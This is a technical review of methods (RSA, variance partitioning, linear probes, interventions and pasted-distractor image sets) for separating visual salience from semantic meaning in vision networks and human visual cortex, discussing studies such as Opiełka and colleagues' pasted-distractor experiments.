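Suppose a noisier version of the category layer has a correlation of 0.8 with meaning and −0.4 with salience, and the semantic and salience matrices have a correlation of −0.5 with each other. The numerator is −0.4 − (0.8 × −0.5) = 0, so the apparent negative relation to salience disappears. For the original layer, which matches the semantic matrix perfectly, the formula gives 0/0 because removing the influence of meaning leaves no variation for salience to explain.

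Variance partitioning still works in that case. The researcher predicts the layer's distances from the semantic matrix, from the salience matrix and from both together, and records the share of variation (*R*²) that each prediction explains. The share explained only by salience is the *R*² for both matrices together minus the *R*² for the semantic matrix alone. The share common to salience and semantic content is the sum of the two single-matrix *R*² values minus the *R*² for both together.

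The table applies this to the category layer and to a second layer with four units, one each for dog, car, salient and plain. In the second layer, the salient dog produces (1, 0, 1, 0) and the plain car produces (0, 1, 0, 1).

| Layer | Correlation with meaning | Correlation with salience | Unique to meaning | Unique to salience | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category only | 1 | −0.5 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
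| Category and salience equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 75% | −50% |

For the category layer, the unique share of salience is correctly zero. For the second layer, the two matrices together explain all of the variation in the distances, more than their simple correlations of 0.5 suggest. The matrices are negatively correlated, so each predicts the distances better when the other is included. This makes the shared part negative, which shows that a "shared" percentage does not always measure overlapping information.

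In *Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components*, Jozwik, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023) applied a more elaborate version of this approach to brain recordings. Fifteen people had viewed 92 pictures of objects while a scanner measured the magnetic fields their brain activity produced. The researchers tried to predict the distances between the brain's responses from the layers of two vision networks and from 229 labels that people had given to the objects, such as "green", "eye" and "face". Each label had its own matrix, in which the distance between two pictures was 1 if the label applied to only one of them.

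Jozwik and colleagues estimated a weight for each matrix from 84 of the pictures and tested the predictions on the other eight, repeating this until they had predictions for every pair. In early visual areas, the network layers explained the responses better than the labels did, starting 66 milliseconds after a picture appeared. In higher areas, the labels explained them better, starting at 146 milliseconds. Names of object parts and basic categories accounted for the labels' advantage.

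The researchers did not allow negative weights because, in a system that encodes several properties along separate dimensions, encoding a property more strongly can only increase the distance between images that differ in it. The squared distance between two images in such a system is the sum of their squared differences on each dimension. A negative correlation with salience must then come from the other properties that the system encodes.

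However, *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) compares RSA with regression and notes that fitting a weight to each feature, as regression does, can improve the fit of two competing models without making them easier to tell apart. This is most likely when the models share features that matter to the response, as models of salience and meaning often do for photographs.

These methods can remove only the influences that the researcher has measured, and an important one is similarity between the images themselves. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that networks with random weights can appear similar because they receive the same images, and images with similar pixels produce similar activations in almost any early layer. In an example with 20 small photographs, adjusting for this effect reduced the first-layer similarity of two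 random ResNets to 0.43, compared with 0.72 for a trained network and its fine-tuned version. A matrix of pixel distances would be a sensible extra control when comparing early layers with saliency maps.

### Linear probes and interventions

RSA compares all of a layer's activations at once, so it can miss a property that accounts for little of their variation. Suppose one unit responds to dogs with an activation of 10, another responds to cars with 10, and a third responds to salience with 1. The third unit shows exactly which of the four images are salient. Yet the layer's Spearman correlation with the salience matrix is −0.22, because the distances between images depend mostly on category.

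A linear probe would find the information easily. It learns a weight for each unit and adds up the weighted activations,

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*,

choosing the weights and the constant *b* so that salient images score above zero and plain ones below. In this example, the third unit needs a positive weight and the others need none. The same method can predict a graded value, such as how salient an object is.

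Researchers must test a probe on images left out of its training set, because a layer with thousands of units offers many accidental ways to separate a small set of images. A crossed design allows a stricter test, in which researchers train the probe to separate salient from plain dogs and then test it on salient and plain cars. If it succeeds, the layer encodes salience in a similar way for both categories. A probe trained on a mixture of photographs might instead succeed by recognising objects that are usually salient.

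*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) provides evidence that uneven encoding affects RSA in trained networks. The paper compares many pairs of small networks, each trained on two tasks. RSA should rate pairs with both tasks in common as the most similar, followed by pairs with one in common, but it did not reliably do so when some features drove the activations more than others. *Representation biases* adds that simple features may be represented more strongly and consistently than complex ones. RSA may therefore make a layer seem to encode more local contrast, and less about the relations between objects, than it does.

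A probe is a better test of whether a layer contains information about a property, while RSA is better at showing how much that property shapes the distances between images in the layer. Opiełka and colleagues describe RSA as measuring how much information about the images can be decoded from the activations, but the example with three units shows why that description is too strong.

Neither method shows that the network uses the information. To test this, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the output, as Huang and Chang did with their counting network. With a crossed image set, the researcher could run the network on an image of a plain dog, replace one layer's activations with those from the matching image of a salient dog, and then run the remaining layers. If the score for "dog" changes, the difference between the two sets of activations affects the network's answer.

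Another approach is to remove the direction that a probe has found. If *u* is a list of weights scaled to a length of 1, the altered activations are

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *u*)*u*.

Removing *u* stops the probe from separating salient from plain images along that direction. But other directions may still carry information about salience, and *u* may also carry some information about category, in which case removing it could reduce accuracy for a reason unrelated to salience. Researchers can check for this by testing a category probe before and after removing *u*, and by removing random directions for comparison.

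### Unlike systems that look alike

The best-known criticism of RSA concerns images in which different properties produce similar distances. Dujmović and colleagues describe one system that encodes only how shiny objects are and another that encodes only their shape. If glossy balloons resemble light bulbs in both respects, and dogs differ from light bulbs in both, the two systems will produce similar distance matrices. RSA would then give them a high similarity score even though they encode different properties.

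To test this in trained networks, the researchers trained copies of the convolutional network VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They used the ordinary photographs for one copy. For other copies, they added a single coloured pixel to each photograph, in a position that depended on its category. These copies learned to rely entirely on the pixel, classifying the altered images perfectly but performing at about chance when the pixel was missing.

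In one version, the researchers placed two categories' pixels close together if the ordinary network represented the categories as similar, and far apart if it represented them as different. When the test images contained the pixels, the RSA score between this pixel-reading network and the ordinary one was close to the maximum, about as high as between two networks that had learned from ordinary photographs. The score was much lower when the pixel positions did not follow the ordinary network's distances between categories.

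Dujmović and colleagues obtained similar results with recordings from the brain. They added a small white patch to each of 3,200 images that macaques had viewed, and trained networks that relied entirely on the patch. With suitable patch positions, these networks matched the monkeys' higher visual cortex as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. In a further experiment, they placed the pixels for related categories, such as human faces and animal faces, near one another, without using brain data to choose the positions. The resulting score in a comparison with human visual cortex matched that of an ordinary network.

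These experiments show that a high score can be misleading, but the researchers built the misleading property into the images. They acknowledge that their results do not establish whether such properties explain the scores in existing studies. The experiment with related categories makes that explanation more plausible, because dogs and cats resemble each other in colour, texture and shape more than either resembles an aeroplane.

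The criticism applies less when RSA compares a system with a matrix that expresses a definite hypothesis, for example that brightness causes the differences between responses. Dujmović and colleagues support this use. A salience matrix from Itti, Koch and Niebur's model comes close to expressing such a hypothesis, because every step of the calculation is known. A caption matrix is less transparent, since it depends on a trained language network. Comparing a vision network with the brain is the most doubtful use, because both are complex and many properties of the photographs could explain a match.

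Some researchers would reply that the pattern of distances is the representation, so two systems with matching distances represent the images alike by definition. Philosophers call this position holism. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the match can vanish when the test images change. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen defend RSA on more practical grounds, arguing that it is useful to ignore how a system spreads information over individual neurons because later stages can often use the information regardless. Dujmović and colleagues accept this but object that RSA also ignores which properties of the image the information is about.

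*Statistical inference on representational geometries* presents another response, a statistical method that treats both the people and the images as samples from larger populations, so that conclusions extend to new images of the same kind. This matters because the entries of a matrix are not independent. In a set of 1,150 photographs, each one appears in 1,149 pairs. But the method cannot reveal a misleading property shared by the whole population of images.

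Bowers and others have made a wider critique of deep neural networks as models of human vision. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) replied in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* that such networks are a language for expressing hypotheses. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues responded to the commentaries in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*. They agree that networks will have an important role but still disagree about what models are for. Grujičić (2024) argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that RSA leaves open whether a network recognises objects by the same mechanism as the brain.

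RSA can also make two systems look different when they encode the same information. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four units that encode a direction on a circle, such as the direction of an arrow. The units prefer directions 90 degrees apart, and each responds to half of the circle. If the units prefer up, right, down and left, arrows pointing up and right produce activations with a cosine distance of 1. If all four preferences turn by 45 degrees, the distance falls to 0.5. The RSA matrices therefore differ, although a linear readout can recover the arrow's direction perfectly in both cases.

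In a theoretical study of simple linear networks, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds that RSA reliably reflects what a network does only if constraints on the network allow just one similarity matrix. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that information irrelevant to the task can dominate the comparison and make functionally equivalent networks look arbitrarily different. A low correlation with salience or meaning is therefore also weak evidence about what a network can do with its activations.

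Controlled images address the problem directly. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmović et al., 2024) calls for more RSA studies that manipulate images in theoretically motivated ways. Pasting distractors into images is one way to do this.

### Statistical control without altering the images

Researchers can also separate salience from meaning statistically, without altering the photographs. Hayes and Henderson (2021) did this in *Deep saliency models learn low-, mid-, and high-level features* for three networks that predict where people look: DeepGaze II, MSI-Net and SAM-ResNet. All three build on networks trained to recognise objects, so their predictions could depend on contrast, objects or both.

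One hundred people viewed 100 indoor and outdoor scenes for 12 seconds each, either to memorise them or to rate how much they liked them. They made 334,725 fixations. Hayes and Henderson averaged the network's prediction and the values of five maps over the area around each fixation. The low-level map came from a contrast model, and the high-level map was a meaning map. Two mid-level maps showed the symmetry of nearby contours and the density of the points where contours meet. The fifth map showed closeness to the centre of the picture.

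A regression then estimated how strongly each map was related to the network's predictions, holding the other maps constant and allowing for differences between viewers and between scenes. The researchers put all the maps on the same scale, so a coefficient of 0.45 means that an increase of one standard deviation in the map goes with an increase of 0.45 standard deviations in the prediction.

| Network | Meaning | Salience | Symmetry | Junctions | Closeness to centre | Meaning × salience |
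|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSI-Net | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| DeepGaze II | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| SAM-ResNet | 0.28 | 0.27 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

All three networks' predictions were related to both meaning and salience, but only weakly to the two mid-level properties. For DeepGaze II, meaning had a larger coefficient than salience, which fits earlier evidence that this network responds to faces and text as well as to contrast.

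The last column shows how the effect of salience changed with meaning. In DeepGaze II, the coefficient for salience fell from 0.25 at places of average meaning to about 0.10 at places two standard deviations above average. In SAM-ResNet, it rose from 0.27 to about 0.45 over the same range. The networks predicted fixations about equally well, so comparing their accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

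Statistical control has advantages over altered images because it applies to ordinary photographs without pasted edges, covers their whole range of salience and meaning, and can include many properties at once. But it can only separate two properties where they already differ. If nearly all very meaningful places in the photographs are also salient, the estimate for meaningful places that are not salient depends on few examples and on the assumption that the regression has the right form.

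The results also depend on the maps. If the contrast model misses some kind of contrast that raises people's ratings of meaning, the regression will attribute that contrast's effect to meaning. Hayes and Henderson caution that the networks may use mid-level features other than the two they measured. The analysis covers only the places where people looked, so it may misrepresent the relation between salience and meaning elsewhere. A place with little meaning may have attracted the eye only because it was unusually salient.

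Altering an image avoids some of these assumptions. A researcher can raise the contrast of only the dog in a photograph, then directly measure the change in the network's prediction. The researcher can also create combinations that ordinary photographs rarely contain. Hayes and Henderson's photographs had no out-of-place objects, so regression on them cannot show how a network would respond to a sofa in the middle of a street. Hayes and Henderson name scenes with such objects as a subject for future work.

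## Pasting distractors into photographs

Opiełka and colleagues made each image by pasting a small photograph (the distractor) over the edge of a larger one (the target). Both photographs come from COCO, whose captions the researchers used to measure meaning. By pasting different distractors into the same target, they could vary salience and meaning separately while keeping most of the picture the same. They presented the work as a poster at a 2024 workshop on representational alignment, the study of how closely different systems' representations match.

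### Building the four versions

The distractor takes up 10% of the target's area. If the two have the same proportions, the distractor is about 32% as wide and as high as the target, since √0.1 ≈ 0.316. If the target spans the full width of a 224-pixel network input, the distractor is about 71 pixels wide.

The researchers paste the distractor at a random position touching the border of the target photograph. A central rectangle with about 37% of the photograph's width and height therefore always stays visible, and photographers usually put their subject there.

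Itti, Koch and Niebur's model computes a saliency map of 256 × 256 values for the target before and after a distractor is pasted in. The distractor counts as salient if the cosine distance between the two maps is above the 95th percentile of distances in a sample of 1,000 pairs of photographs, and as non-salient if it is below the 5th percentile.

The distance between two photographs' caption embeddings measures how much they differ in meaning. These distances were computed for a collection of 5,000 photographs, which has about 12.5 million pairs. A distractor counts as semantically different from a photograph if their distance is above the 99th percentile, and as similar if it is below the 1st. On average, each photograph has about 50 semantically similar partners and 50 semantically different ones.

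In one published example, the control distractor and the salient distractor both show elephants. The table shows all four versions of a similar target. The plates of food are invented to complete the example.

| Version | Shift in the saliency map | Caption distance from the target | Distractor for an elephant photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Below the 5th percentile | Below the 1st percentile | Elephants that blend in |
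| Salient | Above the 95th percentile | Below the 1st percentile | Elephants that stand out |
| Semantic | Below the 5th percentile | Above the 99th percentile | A plate of food that blends in |
| Both | Above the 95th percentile | Above the 99th percentile | A plate of food that stands out |

There are 1,150 targets, each in five versions including the unaltered photograph, which makes 5,750 images.

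Under these limits, a randomly chosen distractor would qualify as a control with a probability of 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, if the two measures were independent. The probability would be the same for each of the other three versions. A collection of 5,000 photographs would then contain only two or three candidates per version for each target, unless the researcher tried several positions. To match the distractors on anything else, the researcher would need a larger collection or looser limits.

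### What the control version removes

Comparing the other versions with the control removes the pasting effects they share, including any from adding a second scene at a different scale.

For an earlier image set, described in *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues cut the main object out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes and pasted it onto other backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the unaltered photographs correctly, 82.3% when the new background came from the object's own class, and 76.3% when it came from a random class. With the same-class backgrounds as a control, only 6.0 of the 19.9 percentage points lost on random backgrounds depend on the class of the background. The other 13.9 come from cutting, pasting and losing the original surroundings.

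A control removes only effects that are equally strong in both versions, and the effect of a pasted picture's edge depends on the picture. A sunlit beach pasted into a dark forest has a much sharper rectangular outline than a shady path in the same place. A layer that responds to long straight edges would respond more to the beach, even if it didn't respond to salient things without such an outline.

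Salient distractors may also contain more contrast or lie in plainer parts of the target. The same picture changes the saliency map more when pasted into a clear sky than among leaves, so choosing distractors that cause a large shift in the map probably favours plain surroundings. Opiełka and colleagues do not report matching contrast or position across the versions. Their salient and control versions therefore differ in salience and in whatever else tends to accompany a large shift.

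### A shift in the map is not always a salient distractor

The salience criterion depends on how much the whole map changes, and a distractor can change the map by hiding something. Suppose a simplified saliency map has two values, one for the elephants in the middle and one for the corner where the distractor will go. If the corner is empty and the distractor stands out, the map might change from (4, 0) to (4, 3). If the corner contains a bright red jeep and a dull distractor covers it, the map might change from (4, 3) to (4, 0). The cosine distance is the same in both cases:

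1 − (4 × 4 + 0 × 3) / (4 × 5) = 0.2.

The dull distractor would count as salient, while a bright distractor that covered the jeep might leave the salience map almost unchanged and count as non-salient. Such cases may be rare because the border of a photograph often contains little of interest. A researcher can find them by also checking the salience values inside the pasted rectangle.

Even a correctly classified distractor changes only where salience lies in the picture. The elephants in the target may have lower values in the saliency map, but their pixels and their contrast with the surrounding grass are the same in every version. The set can therefore test how a layer reacts to a salient addition, but not whether the layer would represent the elephants differently if they themselves were more or less conspicuous.

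### Similar captions and shared categories

Two photographs can have a small caption distance and still show different categories. "A man riding a horse on a beach" and "a man riding a bicycle on a beach" may have similar embeddings, although a classifier should give them different labels. Two photographs of dogs may also have very different captions if one dog is catching a frisbee and the other is asleep in a kitchen. The semantic versions therefore test a broad change of subject, which may or may not include a change of category.

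The control distractor also carries meaning. When both photographs show elephants, the distractor gives the network more evidence for "elephant". Results on the semantic and control versions could then differ because the plate of food interferes with the target or because the extra elephants support it. Another version, with a distractor that has similar colours and texture but no recognisable content, would help distinguish these two effects.

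The size of the distractor also matters. If the pasted photograph covers 10% of the combined picture, a dog that fills 5% of the photograph fills only 0.5% of the picture. At 224 × 224 pixels that is about 250 pixels, roughly the area of one patch in a ViT that uses 16-pixel patches. Some semantic distractors may have little effect because the network cannot recognise anything in them. Running the network on each shrunken distractor alone, against a plain background, would identify these cases.

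### Checks for a pasted image set

The simplest improvement is to paste all four distractors at the same place in each target. Every version would then hide the same pixels and have the pasted edges in the same positions. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) applies this rule to the images of Xiao and colleagues, keeping two versions as a pair only if they contain the same foreground object in the same position.

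Contrast needs more care, because a distractor must contrast with its surroundings to be salient. It does not need more internal contrast or fine detail, so researchers can match distractors on both and vary only how much they differ from their surroundings. When comparing semantic and control distractors, researchers can also match average brightness and colour.

Varying how pasted objects are blended into a photograph tests whether their edges affect a model. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) found that these edges substantially degraded object detectors trained on pasted objects. It therefore produced several versions of each scene, changing only the blending method. This raised the detectors' average precision, a standard score for finding objects, by 8 points compared with no blending. Pasted images have other known faults, and *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object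 Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) lists mismatched lighting, shadows and colour tones among them.

Researchers can also check a finished image set by softening the edges of its pasted distractors. If a layer's response to salient distractors then falls sharply, the edges probably caused part of the original response. However, the two common families of blending methods can remove the contrast that made the distractor salient, because one makes colours continuous across the boundary and the other adjusts the colours of the whole insert to fit its surroundings. Researchers would have to recalculate the saliency map after blending, or fade only the outermost pixels.

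Running a second saliency model would show whether the classification of distractors depends on the details of the first. *Understanding Visual Saliency of Outlier Items in Product Search* (2025) ran Itti and Koch's model and GBVS on the same screenshots of search results. GBVS is biased towards the centre, which makes it a poor choice for distractors at the border, so AWS, another untrained contrast model, would be more suitable. Distractors that the two models classify differently could be left out.

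Neither model can show that people notice the salient distractors sooner. To test this, researchers could time viewers' searches or track where their eyes go first. Each viewer should see only one version of each target, because anyone who has seen one version will look for the insert in the next. A sample of 50 targets would need 200 images with distractors and four groups of viewers.

*Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps* (2026) is a precedent for adding gaze data to controlled images. It uses the 36 images in Murlidaran and Eckstein's matched pairs and adds recordings from 20 more people to the original 25 for each image.

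Researchers should also check whether salience and meaning are correlated in the finished set, because the percentiles set a minimum for salient distractors but no maximum. Photographs with similar captions often look alike, so a salient picture of elephants may barely pass the minimum in a photograph of elephants, while a plate of food may far exceed it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average shift in the saliency map is 0.02 for the control and semantic versions, 0.30 for the salient version and 0.45 for "both". A layer whose response is ten times the shift would give 0.2, 0.2, 3.0 and 4.5. The interaction would be (4.5 − 0.2) − (3.0 − 0.2) = 1.5. This would wrongly suggest that a change of meaning made the layer more sensitive to salience, when the layer does not respond to meaning. Reporting the average shift and caption distance for each version would reveal the problem.

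The measure of meaning needs a similar test. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the original object from each of 1,137 photographs, filled the gap, and pasted in new objects. They ranked ImageNet's categories by distance from the original object's category and sampled the pasted objects from the whole range, not only the extremes.

They derived these distances from the final layers of ten trained classifiers, which hold a list of weights for each category. In all 35 networks they tested, accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew, by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest to the most distant pairs. The decline remained after they controlled for position, size and the particular object and background. In a separate sample of 30,000 images, it also remained after they controlled for how abrupt the pasted boundaries were.

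But the steady decline did not appear when Bersch and colleagues measured distance with CLIP's text network or WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. Distances between captions also come from language, so a result obtained with them may not hold for a measure based on visual categories. Choosing only the most extreme 1% at each end adds to the uncertainty because it leaves the range in between untested.

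### Objects and scenes in BAM

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a dataset called BAM to test attribution maps. They cut objects out of COCO photographs along their outlines and pasted them at random positions into scenes from the MiniPlaces dataset. Each object is between a third and a half the size of the scene.

The dataset pairs each of ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, with each of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each combination has 1,000 images, making 100,000 in all. Yang and Kim left out scene photographs that already contained any of the ten kinds of object, so that a bedroom labelled "backpack" could not also contain a dog.

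Each image has two correct labels, one for the object and one for the scene. Yang and Kim trained two ResNet-50s on the same images, one with the object labels and the other with the scene labels. They then removed either the objects or the scenes to check what each network relied on.

| Network | Complete images | Object removed | Scene replaced with grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on objects | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
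| Trained on scenes | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

Guessing among ten categories gives 10% accuracy, so each network depended almost entirely on the part of the image it had learned to label. Researchers can therefore use BAM to test methods of analysis, because they know in advance which part matters to each network. They don't have this knowledge for the pasted-photograph set, because Opiełka and colleagues studied networks that others had already trained.

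BAM varies two kinds of semantic content, objects and scenes, but does not control salience. Its pasted objects are large and have cut-out edges, so they probably stand out in most scenes. A further experiment shows, however, that a conspicuous object can affect a network's answer a great deal or very little. Yang and Kim pasted dogs into every image of some scene categories, varied the number of categories, and trained a new network for each number. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing them lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten categories, they were just as visible but no longer helped to identify the scene, and removing them lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%.

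Attribution maps often highlighted pasted objects that barely affected a network's output. Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it left the output almost unchanged. In over 80% of images, most of the attribution methods still gave the dog's region much more weight than they had before the dog was added. The exceptions were Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer, and the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output. Yang and Kim acknowledge that success on BAM does not guarantee correct maps for real photographs, but they consider it an easier test that a reliable method should pass.

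### Digits on photographs in SAGE

*SAGE* (Liang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses "salient" in another sense. It compares a set of images that all contain something extra with a set that lacks it, and calls whatever occurs only in the first set the salient factor. This factor does not have to stand out, and in medical scans it could be a faint sign of disease.

One of their datasets, Digits-ImageNet, consists of ImageNet photographs with and without a handwritten digit. The researchers crop each photograph to 512 × 512 pixels. For the set with digits, they lay a white digit over each photograph in a randomly placed square of 224 × 224 pixels. Only the strokes cover the photograph, so the square has no visible outline. The two sets use different photographs, and the choice of digit does not depend on what the photograph shows.

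The digits have a fixed size and colour, but their visual salience still varies. A white digit stands out against a dark forest and almost disappears against snow. An 8 also usually covers more of the picture than a 1. The set therefore separates the digit from the content of the photograph, but not visual salience from meaning.

Liang and colleagues' tests for leakage, where information about one factor appears in the part meant for the other, are useful for other overlay designs. They split the activations of a fixed vision network into two parts, one for content common to both sets and one for the salient factor. They then trained linear probes to read the digit and the photograph's ImageNet category from each part.

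| Activations | Accuracy for the digit | Accuracy for the photograph's category |
|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 0.328 | 0.765 |
| Salient part | 0.950 | 0.045 |
| Common part | 0.336 | 0.765 |

The salient part contains the digit and very little about the photograph, although an accuracy of 0.045 is still well above chance, which is about 0.001 for ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories. The common part retains all the readable information about the digit. Pictures reconstructed from it show no digit, so looking at them would not reveal the leakage.

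Testing for only one factor can also mislead. When Liang and colleagues removed a penalty that keeps the salient part sparse, a probe could still identify the digit from that part with an accuracy of 0.923. But accuracy for the photograph's category rose from 0.045 to 0.302, so the salient part now contained much more information about the scene.

Researchers could use similar probes on the pasted photographs. For each layer, they could train one probe to identify the target's category and another to identify the distractor's, then test both on new combinations of target and distractor. If the distractor probe failed on distractors that the network recognised on their own, the layer would probably have lost their category in the combined picture. If both probes succeeded, a change in the distances between images in that layer would not mean that the distractor had erased the target.

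## What pasted distractors revealed about networks and the visual cortex

In April 2024, Opiełka and colleagues reported how strongly ResNets and ViTs encode salience and meaning. Some were trained on ImageNet's category labels and others on CLIP's captions. The researchers ran the networks on unaltered photographs and on versions with pasted distractors, and compared the networks with human brain recordings.

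### Salience and meaning in unaltered photographs

On unaltered photographs, the correlation between a layer and the captions generally rose with depth, but in some ViTs it peaked before the final layers and then fell. The correlation could fall even if these networks lost no information about what the photographs show. A network trained on ImageNet must tell apart more than a hundred breeds of dog, while most people who write a caption put "dog". If the last layers push the breeds apart, the distances between images may match the captions less well.

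Language models can show a similar pattern. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) ran image descriptions through language models and compared each layer with people's judgements of how alike the images were. In the two models that best matched these judgements, the match was closest in the middle-to-late layers, not the last ones.

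Among networks trained to classify objects, ResNets carried more information about salience than ViTs. Opiełka and colleagues had expected this because ResNets rely on small neighbourhoods. But the two designs also differ in how finely they record position. For an image 224 pixels wide, the first main stage of a ResNet-50 has 56 × 56 positions, while a ViT with 16-pixel patches has 14 × 14. A saliency map describes where things stand out, so part of the difference could come from spatial detail rather than sensitivity to contrast.

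CLIP training strengthened the encoding of meaning in both ResNets and ViTs. It affected salience mainly in ResNets, whose early layers correlated negatively with the saliency maps. Opiełka and colleagues call this suppression of salience. In their discussion, they say CLIP affected salience in both designs, but their results support the narrower claim about ResNets.

### What the distractors changed

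Salient distractors disturbed the later layers of ImageNet-trained ResNets more than those of CLIP-trained ResNets. For example, a brightly lit inset of other elephants in a photograph of elephants would tend to alter the ImageNet-trained network's representation more than the CLIP-trained network's. This fits the idea that CLIP training makes a ResNet less sensitive to visual salience.

ΔRSA, the measure of disturbance, depends partly on how strongly a layer correlated with the original saliency maps before the distractor was added. If a distractor removes all of that correlation, ΔRSA will be 0.30 for a layer that began at 0.30 but only 0.05 for one that began at 0.05. A smaller ΔRSA in CLIP-trained ResNets could therefore mean that the distractor affects their layers less, or that their layers correlated less with the saliency maps to begin with.

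The experiment does not test whether CLIP-trained ResNets' suppression of salience in early layers causes their resistance to salient distractors in late ones. A researcher could test this by running a network on a photograph with a salient distractor, replacing one early layer's activations with those from the control version, and checking how much of the later disturbance disappears.

In ViTs, by contrast, CLIP training made the networks more sensitive to semantic distractors. This may reflect good scene recognition rather than a weakness. If a plate of food is pasted into a photograph of elephants, a full description of the new picture should mention the food, so a network that represents the whole picture well should change its representation. ΔRSA counts this change as disturbance because it still compares the layer with captions of the elephants alone. Captions written for the combined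 pictures would show whether the network had stopped representing the elephants or represented both the elephants and the food.

Opiełka and colleagues also measured how the distractors affected classification. Semantic distractors, whether salient or not, lowered accuracy in both ResNets and ViTs, with and without CLIP training. The ViTs also lost accuracy when the distractor was semantically similar to the target, even if it was not salient. Some of the errors must therefore come from the pasting itself.

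This test is rather forgiving because it allows a network five guesses. The network could name the food first and the elephant fifth and still be correct. A distractor could therefore greatly reduce the network's confidence in the right answer without changing its accuracy. Measuring the change in the target category's score would detect smaller effects.

Separate research also suggests that CLIP-trained ViTs respond strongly to things other than the main object. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) examined how much networks depend on "spurious" features, which often accompany a category without being part of it, such as the water around a boat. Among 42 networks trained on ImageNet, transformers were more sensitive to these features than convolutional networks. CLIP transformers not trained on ImageNet's labels were highly susceptible. These results are only loosely comparable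 to those for semantic distractors, because spurious features usually fit the scene.

### The claim that networks suppress salience

As the artificial examples in the discussion of RSA showed, a negative correlation with salience does not establish that a layer suppresses it. Negative correlations also occur in comparisons that nobody would describe as suppression. Bavaresco and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some layers of vision networks matched a brain area that responds to faces but correlated negatively with an area that responds to places. A simple explanation is that the two areas order the same images differently, so a layer that resembles one will tend to disagree with the other. Similarly, early ResNet layers could correlate negatively with salience because they respond to fine texture, which may order the images differently than salience does.

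The network's design is another possible cause. The ResNets that OpenAI released with CLIP begin with three small convolutions instead of one large one, then reduce the resolution by averaging neighbouring activations, where a standard ResNet keeps only the strongest. If four neighbouring activations are 0, 0, 0 and 8, keeping the maximum gives 8 and averaging gives 2, so the CLIP version weakens an isolated strong response that the standard network passes on at full strength. This difference affects the early layers, where the negative correlations appeared. Training the modified design on ImageNet labels would show whether the design or the captions matter more.

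Even if the early layers give less weight to salience, later stages may still be able to recover it. The gaze model by Kümmerer and colleagues predicts where people look by applying a small readout network to features from CLIP and DINOv2. As in DeepGaze II, the readout can only combine what those features already contain, so they must hold information about what attracts the eye. But that information includes faces and text as well as contrast, and some of it comes from DINOv2, so the model does not show how much low-level salience CLIP preserves. A linear probe trained to predict a contrast-based saliency map from each CLIP layer would measure this.

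### Comparison with the visual cortex

To find out whether the brain treats salience in the same way, Opiełka and colleagues used the Natural Scenes Dataset (Allen and colleagues, 2022). It contains functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings from eight people who looked at COCO photographs while doing a memory task. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. These changes occur a few seconds after neurons in a voxel become more active.

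The comparison used 872 of the photographs, which form 379,756 pairs. For each region of the visual cortex, the pattern of voxel responses replaced a layer's activations, and the rest of the RSA calculation stayed the same. The semantic matrix again came from COCO's captions.

Salience was most strongly represented in the early visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. No region showed the negative correlations found in early ResNet layers. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that suppressing salience is not a brain-like strategy.

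Recordings from individual neurons also point to a link between salience and early vision. *Correspondence between Monkey Visual Cortices and Layers of a Saliency Map Model* (Wagatsuma, Hidaka and Tamura, 2021) compares existing recordings from monkeys with the layers of a convolutional network trained on 11,580 images to predict human fixations. Unlike DeepGaze II, this network started from random values rather than features from an object classifier. The recordings came from 691 neurons in V1 (the first area of the visual cortex), 494 in V4 (an intermediate area) and 294 in the inferior temporal cortex (which responds to complex shapes and objects).

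Wagatsuma and colleagues used RSA and found that every layer of the network corresponded to V1, with the closest matches in an early layer and a fairly late one. They interpret this as support for the hypothesis that V1 computes salience. But the 64 test images showed surfaces such as bark, feathers and fur, not scenes with several objects, and the monkeys were under anaesthesia. The result shows that a network trained to predict gaze shares features with V1, but not that V1 represents which object in a photograph stands out.

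Suppression in the brain might not appear as a negative correlation in fMRI. Each voxel contains many thousands of neurons, so if some respond more to salient things and others respond less, the effects may cancel. The signal is also slow, so it mixes the first response to an image with later signals that return from higher areas. A brief period of suppression could disappear in the average.

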